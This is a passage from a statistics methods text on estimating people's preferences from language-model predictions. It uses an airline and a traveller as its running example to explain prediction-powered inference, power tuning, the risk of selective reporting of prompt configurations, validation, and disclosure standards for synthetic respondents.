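The 200 people's answers alone have a standard error of √(0.58 × 0.42/200), or 0.035, which gives a 95% interval of 51–65%. Using the model as well narrows the interval to 54–64%.

If the model disagrees with 37% of people, the standard error is 0.043 and the interval is 51% to 67%. The correction is still 11 points because the extra errors in each direction cancel out, but they make it less precise. The airline would have got a better estimate from the human answers alone, since with these figures adding the model helps only if it disagrees with fewer than about 25% of people.

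Once there are thousands of predictions, adding more barely improves the estimate. Even with 13% disagreement, going from 10,000 predictions to a million would lower the standard error only from 0.0247 to 0.0243. To improve the estimate much further, the airline needs a better model or answers from more people.

The method treats people's answers as correct. If travellers tell an interviewer that they prefer the direct flight but then book the cheaper one, the corrected estimate will overstate how many travellers book the direct flight.

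### Giving a poor model less weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve the problem of the poor model by multiplying its predictions by a weight, λ. The estimate becomes

people's average + λ × (model's average over everyone − model's average in the small sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the estimate above, and setting λ = 0 gives an estimate that uses only the people's answers. For any fixed λ, the estimate is still right on average, because the two model averages have the same expected value.

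The variance is now

(variance of *Y* − 2λ × covariance of *Y* and *f* + λ² × variance of *f*) / *n* + λ² × variance of *f* / *N*

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight:

λ = covariance of *Y* and *f* / ((1 + *n*/*N*) × variance of *f*)

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic call this choice power tuning. The table shows the results of using it on both versions of the airline's survey. The last column shows how many people the airline would have to ask to get the same precision without a model.

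| Model | Weight λ | Estimate | Standard error | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58% | 0.035 | 200 |
| Disagrees with 13% | 1 | 59% | 0.025 | 399 |
| Disagrees with 13% | 0.79 | 58.8% | 0.024 | 437 |
| Disagrees with 37% | 1 | 59% | 0.043 | 135 |
| Disagrees with 37% | 0.23 | 58.2% | 0.034 | 210 |

Using the poor model at full weight loses as much information as discarding 65 of the 200 interviews. Power tuning avoids this loss, but the poor model then adds only as much information as ten more interviews would.

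In simulations with 10,000 predictions, power tuning performed like full weighting when the predictions were accurate and like using the human answers alone when the predictions were very noisy. At noise levels in between, it did better than both. The theoretical guarantee is for large samples, because the analyst has to estimate the weight λ from the same human answers. With 20 people instead of 200, the estimate could be far from the best weight.

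### Mixed-subjects designs

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, apply prediction-powered inference to social science experiments. They treat people's answers as the gold standard and a language model's predictions as observations that may or may not be informative. A researcher can then decide in advance how many people to recruit, based on how well the model predicts their answers.

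For an average, the benefit depends on the correlation between the model's predictions and people's answers, which Broska and colleagues use to measure how interchangeable the two are. At the best weight, the variance is the variance from people alone multiplied by

1 − correlation² / (1 + *n*/*N*)

The correlation is 0.74 for the airline's better model and 0.22 for the poorer one. The airline would need answers from about 610 people to reach a standard error of 0.02 without a model, about 280 with the better model and about 580 with the poorer one. Human answers typically cost a few dollars each, so only the better model would save much money.

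The models in the previous section look more like the poorer one. With a correlation of 0.19, the top of the range for Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's decision models, 200 interviews combined with model predictions would give an estimate about as precise as 207 interviews alone. Even with a correlation of 0.30, higher than most of those for Zhang and Ma's digital twins, the equivalent would be only 219. Prediction-powered inference would still be valid with these models, but the gain in precision would hardly justify the effort.

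Van Loon and Kanopka, in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, study randomised experiments in which researchers have predictions for everyone but observe only some people's responses. Suppose the airline wants to know whether advertising the stop as a chance to explore Lisbon makes more people choose the one-stop flight. Across a large sample, the model predicts that the advertisement will raise the share by 12 percentage points. The airline then asks 400 people, half of whom see the advertisement. The share is 4 points higher among those who see it, while the model predicted 11 points for the same people. The corrected effect is

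12 + (4 − 11) = 5 points

If the model overestimates the popularity of the one-stop flight by the same amount in both groups, the error cancels even without correction. The predicted effect is biased only if the error differs between the groups.

Effects are harder to estimate than shares, because both groups contribute error. If the standard error in each group is 2.5 percentage points, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points, and the 95% interval for the effect runs from −2 to 12 points. The airline still couldn't be confident that the advertisement has any effect.

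### Who has to be in the human sample

The small sample must be a random sample of the population the airline cares about. Suppose 80% of travellers are on holiday and 20% are on business. The model overestimates the preference for direct flights by 15 points among holiday travellers and underestimates it by 5 points among business travellers, so its average error is 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 5 = 11 points.

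If business travellers make up half of the people who agree to an interview, the measured error will average only 5 points. The corrected estimate will be about 65% instead of 59%, and the standard error will not reflect this bias. The analyst can avoid this by measuring the error separately in each group and weighting the results by the groups' true shares, as long as the people interviewed in each group are typical of it.

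As with conformal prediction, the analyst has to choose the configuration without looking at the 200 answers, or the interval will be too narrow. The analyst can use answers from a separate group of people to choose a template.

A population estimate is still useful for predicting an individual's choice. If the airline knows only that Ana is one of its travellers, 59% is a reasonable probability that she prefers the direct flight. But subtracting 11 points from the model's prediction for each traveller would not necessarily calibrate those predictions.

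### Changing the template or version between samples

The model's average cancels only if the same configuration produced the predictions for both samples. Suppose the analyst runs the model on the 10,000 travellers in June, and the provider updates it before the interviews in September. Let *F*₁ be the share that the old version would predict for the whole population and *F*₂ the share that the new one would. The expected value of the estimate is now

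*F*₁ + (θ − *F*₂) = θ + (*F*₁ − *F*₂)

The whole average difference between the versions goes into the estimate as an error.

The new version could cause this error even if it is more accurate. Suppose it predicts that 60% of the 200 people prefer the direct flight, compared with the 58% who do, and disagrees with only 10% of them. The analyst combines this small correction with the old version's 70% and gets

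70% + (58% − 60%) = 68%

The standard error falls to 0.023 because the new version's answers match people's answers more often. The 95% interval is then about 64% to 72%, which excludes the true share of 59% even though the analyst has asked 200 people.

Power tuning would not fix this. It multiplies the difference between versions by λ, and λ is about 0.90 here because the new version predicts the 200 people well. The estimate would fall only to 67%.

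Changing the template has the same effect, which could be large given the differences Cummins found between configurations. An analyst can easily do this without noticing, for example by adding details to the prompts for people who gave interviews because more is known about them. The error in those predictions would then no longer be a valid estimate of the error in the predictions for the other 10,000.

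The estimate is fairly easy to fix, because the people's answers do not depend on the model and remain valid. The analyst can run the new version on all 10,000 travellers. If it predicts 61%, the corrected estimate is 61% + (58% − 60%) = 59%. Running it on a random 1,000 of them would be almost as precise, with a standard error of 0.027 instead of 0.023.

It is better to prevent the problem by shuffling the 200 people in with the 10,000 and sending all the prompts in one batch. If the provider changes the model partway through, the change will affect about the same proportion of each sample, and its average effect will cancel. The analyst can also use several templates if they are assigned at random in the same proportions to both samples.

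## Reporting an inferred preference and its uncertainty

Suppose an analyst estimates Ana's *w* with five wordings and four model versions, averaging over both orders of the flights. The 20 combinations give estimates from $94 to $168, with an average of $130. Sixteen are above $110, which favours the direct flight, and the other four are below $110, which favours the alternative. An analyst who reported only one of the 20 could make Ana appear to prefer either flight, and readers could not tell that other combinations gave the opposite result.

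Even an honest analyst who expects Ana to be thrifty may keep rewriting the prompt until the answer looks sensible.

### What selective reporting can do

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often the choice of configuration leads to a wrong conclusion. They studied text annotation, in which a model labels texts, rather than predictions about people. In one task, models labelled sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. A researcher could use these labels to test whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. Baumann and colleagues ran 2,361 such tests with 18 models and at least five prompts per task, and compared each conclusion with the one from human labels.

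With the leading models, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong, averaged over two error rates. When the human labels showed no difference, 26% of tests using GPT-4o found one, and when the human labels did show a difference, 36% of tests missed or reversed it. Choosing conclusions at random would give an average of about 62%. The rate of false positives approached 70% when the human labels only just failed to show a significant difference, but in those cases a slightly different set of human labels might also have changed the verdict.

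Deliberately choosing a model and prompt for their result does much more damage. GPT-4o reversed the direction of a real difference in only 4% of tests, but for 68.3% of the real differences, at least one combination of model and prompt gave a significant result in the opposite direction. That figure includes some very small models, which a reviewer might reject. With only the seven best models, an analyst could still find a false positive in 69.7% of the tests where the human labels showed no difference. All of these models are now old.

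At least one configuration also gave the correct conclusion in more than 96% of tests. Since an analyst can nearly always find a configuration that supports a claim, true or false, a single supporting configuration is very weak evidence.

### Showing every configuration

A specification curve makes this kind of selection visible. For Ana, it would plot the 20 estimates in order from $94 to $168, above a grid showing which wording and model version produced each one. If all four estimates below $110 came from the same version, readers would see that immediately.

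The analyst still chooses which configurations go into the curve, and can mislead readers by adding ten near-copies of a favourite wording. Some points may also rest on very few answers, so the curve should show the number of usable answers behind each one. In Cummins's reanalysis of the election study, the number of respondents with complete simulated data ranged from 6 to 500 across the 53 usable configurations. Scores still ranged from 0.23 to 0.78 among configurations with at least 100 such respondents, so small samples were not the main cause of the wide range.

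### Committing in advance

Preregistration means recording the configurations, readout and analysis in a dated document before seeing any results. It stops the analyst from choosing a configuration because of the result it gives. Baumann and colleagues recommend both preregistering and reporting the results of every registered configuration, because an analyst who registered 20 and reported one could still choose which result to show.

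Preregistration is easier to fake with models than with people. Recruiting people takes time and money, but Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė ran 14 decision models on 100 profiles for $1.27. An analyst could privately run every configuration, then register the one that gave the most convenient answer. The provider may also retire a registered model version before the study begins, so analysts should name a replacement in the plan.

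A researcher can honestly register a plan that contains a bad configuration. In the earlier example, registering the configuration that gave $145 would not have brought its estimate closer to Ana's true *w* of $90.

### Testing on people's answers

To check the estimates' accuracy, the analyst needs a held-out test set of answers from people who played no part in the choice of configuration. If the analyst collects these answers after registering the plan, the analyst cannot have tuned the configuration to them in a secret trial run.

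Cummins recommends splitting the human data into one part for choosing a configuration and another for confirming it. Both parts need to be large, as his own attempt with 85 people showed. The second part can be used only once, because an analyst who sees a poor result, rewrites the prompt and tests it on the same people is no longer using held-out data.

Many researchers skip validation. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on using language models to label texts. Of the 85 that recommended doing so, 48 disregarded validation.

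### Advice for studies of simulated respondents

Cummins also asks researchers to state in advance what a silicon sample is for, which human data they will compare it with, and which feature of the data it has to reproduce. Without that last commitment, a researcher whose sample fails to rank people correctly can report that it matched their average instead.

Finally, he asks whether to use a silicon sample at all. For example, comparing the meanings of the items in two questionnaires may be a better way to estimate how strongly the questionnaires correlate. And a researcher who needs human data to choose and test a configuration might do better to collect more of it instead. This objection is strong for a single study but weaker for a booking tool, which could use one validation sample to support predictions about thousands of travellers.

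Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė end their October audit with nine recommendations. The first two address scoring errors they had to correct in their own August audit. Researchers should check that human and model answers to negatively worded items run in the same direction, and that the code scores every source on the same components. One question with a known answer is enough to catch reversed scoring. For flights, it could be a choice between a direct flight and a one-stop flight that costs more and is no better in any other way. If the data show that most travellers prefer the one-stop, the analyst has probably mixed up the labels.

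They also recommend choosing the readout before scoring, and reporting each component of a combined score with its standard error. Researchers who compare the pattern of correlations between questions should also report how strong the correlations are and the factor structure, which shows how the questions group together. A second human sample of the same size shows how much of any difference is sampling noise.

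The other recommendations are to validate each model version separately, to score probabilities against each person's own answers, and to express the effect of changing a profile in human standard deviations. The choice of unit can change which models look more responsive. When the researchers changed only a person's role at work, the typical decision model moved its answers by 0.22 human standard deviations, compared with 0.47 for text-generating models. A common alternative divides the shift by how much the shift varies within each model's answers. On that measure, the decision models looked slightly more responsive (1.17 compared with 1.05) because their answers contained less noise.

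The audit itself was not preregistered, as its authors acknowledge.

### Disclosure rules

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) updated *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) in June with rules on AI-generated answers. Under the code, only human beings count as participants, and researchers must identify any cases they created with AI. They should not call AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey", because these words imply that the answers came mainly from people.

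Researchers must disclose how they generated the answers, the exact wording of questions, any instructions to chatbots, the dates of data collection and the number of human responses. They must also describe the AI tools' limitations. For human samples recruited without random selection, such as volunteers, AAPOR allows researchers to report measures of precision only if they explain the statistical model behind them and how they validated its assumptions. The same requirement would suit silicon samples, since the usual formula for precision doesn't measure the language model's error.

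Under the rule on generated answers, researchers should "describe how the responses were generated". Describing only the final configuration would seem to satisfy that wording, even if the researcher had tried 19 others, so an analyst who wants to rule out selection has to disclose more than that.

Market researchers have similar guidance. In *Code in Action*, the Insights Association, a US industry body, advises against presenting synthetic data as equivalent to human answers without appropriate validation.

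Full disclosure can conflict with privacy. Publishing the exact prompt about Ana would reveal her travel habits, and removing her name may not be enough to hide her identity. AAPOR's *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026) notes that AI can increase the risk of identifying people even in de-identified data. The analyst can publish the template, describe the personal details in general terms and keep the full prompts in a secure archive.

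### Which interval to report

A reader who sees "$141 to $149" needs to know what the interval describes. These are three possibilities for Ana, using invented figures:

| Interval | What it describes | Ana's *w* |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval over replicates | The average answer that one configuration would give with unlimited calls | $141 to $149 |
| Range across configurations | The lowest and highest of the 20 estimates | $94 to $168 |
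| 95% posterior interval | Where *w* lies with 95% probability, given the evidence and assumptions | $63 to $176 |

The confidence interval comes from 100 calls to the configuration that gave $145 and leaves out every other source of error. In two of Messing's applications, standard errors that ignored those sources were 53% to 70% too small, so the intervals should have been about two to three times as wide.

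A range across configurations has no coverage guarantee. Its width depends partly on how many configurations the analyst tries. If independent estimates have a standard deviation of $21, the expected range is about $49 for five configurations, $78 for 20 and $105 for 100. Even with more configurations, the range can miss the true value, because they may all share an error. Here the range excludes Ana's true *w* of $90. Cummins calls such a range a "specification range" to avoid confusion.

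The posterior interval uses the same prior and standard deviations as the earlier posterior for *w*. With five wordings, four versions and 200 calls in total, the variances for shared error, wording, version and identical calls add up to

40² + 12²/5 + 16²/4 + 20²/200 = 1,695

The average answer of $130 therefore gets a weight of 1,600 / (1,600 + 1,695), or 0.49. The posterior mean is about $120, the standard deviation is $29, and the probability that Ana prefers the direct flight is 0.63. The earlier figure of 0.70 was higher because it relied on the configuration that gave $145.

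This interval has 95% coverage only if the prior and the standard deviations are right.

### A reporting form

The form below covers one person or a population. The analyst should fill in as much as possible before making any calls.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Target | The quantity, whose it is, and the choice it applies to |
| Evidence | What the prompts contain about the person, and how old the information is |
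| Prompts | The full text of every template, including any system prompt |
| Order and labels | The arrangements used, how often, and how the analyst combined them |
| Model | The provider, exact versions, settings and dates of the calls |
| Readout | The rule that turns output into data |
| Refusals | The number of refusals and unusable answers in each configuration, and how the analyst treated them |
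| Replicates | The number of identical calls to each configuration |
| Variation | The result from every configuration tried, and the spread due to wording, order, version and replicates |
| Human validation | The number of held-out people, how they compare with the target, and how the predictions did against a simple benchmark |
| No answer | The conditions under which the analyst makes no prediction |

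The target needs care because preferences, bookings and survey answers can differ. "Ana's flight preference" could mean any of them.

The analyst also has to decide in advance when to give no answer. Otherwise, once they have seen what the travellers chose, they can improve the apparent accuracy by dropping those whose predictions look doubtful. The analyst might give no answer when the refusal rate is high, when a traveller is unlike anyone in the held-out sample, or when the answers to the anchor questions have changed since validation. The decision could also depend on how serious a mistake would be, as in the second report below.

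### Two reports about Ana

Both reports are invented. The first one is bad:

> Using an AI model, we found that Ana prefers the direct flight. She would pay $145 to avoid a stop (95% CI $141 to $149, *n* = 100).

The numbers are correct, but "*n* = 100" suggests 100 people or 100 decisions by Ana, when it means 100 identical calls. The interval appears to rule out any *w* below $110, and the report doesn't mention that other configurations favoured the one-stop flight.

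A good report is longer:

> The best estimate of the most Ana would pay to avoid one stop on her next trip is $120, with a 95% posterior interval of $63 to $176. The direct flight costs $110 more, and the probability that she prefers it is 0.63. A language model produced this estimate from a description of Ana, who did not answer any questions. The description covers how often she flies and why, her luggage, who pays, and a connection she missed, but none of her past choices between flights. On 6 October 2026, the analyst asked four dated model versions for a dollar amount, using five wordings, both orders of the flights and five calls for each combination. The analyst had registered all the prompts and the readout beforehand. Excluding two of the 200 calls, which returned no number, the average answer was $130. Averaged over both orders, the 20 combinations of wording and version gave $94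 to $168, and four were below $110. The standard deviation was $12 between wordings, $16 between versions and $20 between identical calls. Reversing the order changed the average by $3. Data from 200 other travellers suggest a further error of about $40 that all the versions share. The best estimate and its interval allow for these errors. In a test on another 100 travellers with similar trips, intervals calculated this way contained the traveller's measured value 94 times, and the estimates had a typical error of $29, compared with $40 for giving everyone the average. Buying the direct flight for Ana would have an expected loss of about $7. The booking tool asks the traveller whenever the expected loss is above $5, so it will ask her.

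The second report gives the booking tool enough information to select its next step, even though it does not identify Ana's preferred flight. A reader who disagrees with the $40 for shared error can redo the calculation with another figure.

### How much reporting a decision needs

The model calls behind the good report would probably cost little. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė spent $15.05 to run 11 new text-generating models on 100 profiles with 68 questions each. Human answers and the analyst's time cost much more.

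For one trip, even perfect information about Ana's preference would be worth only about $7, too little to justify a full report. But a booking tool might use the same method for 100,000 trips. If the average stakes were similar, mistakes could cost travellers up to $700,000 in total, which would easily justify testing the method on a few hundred people. The company can fill in the form once for the method and keep a short record of the evidence, model version, estimate and probability for each traveller.

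*Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), an AAPOR task force report, also recommends two levels of disclosure. Every study should state what the researchers used AI for, how many people responded, and how humans validated and oversaw the work. Studies that others need to reproduce or audit require more documentation. An airline deciding whether to open a route should provide the fuller documentation, because a mistake could cost millions and the people approving the route probably didn't do the analysis.

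A company that can't afford human validation can still report an inferred preference honestly in one sentence. For example, it can say that a language model guessed that Ana prefers the direct flight, and that nobody has checked how often such guesses are right.
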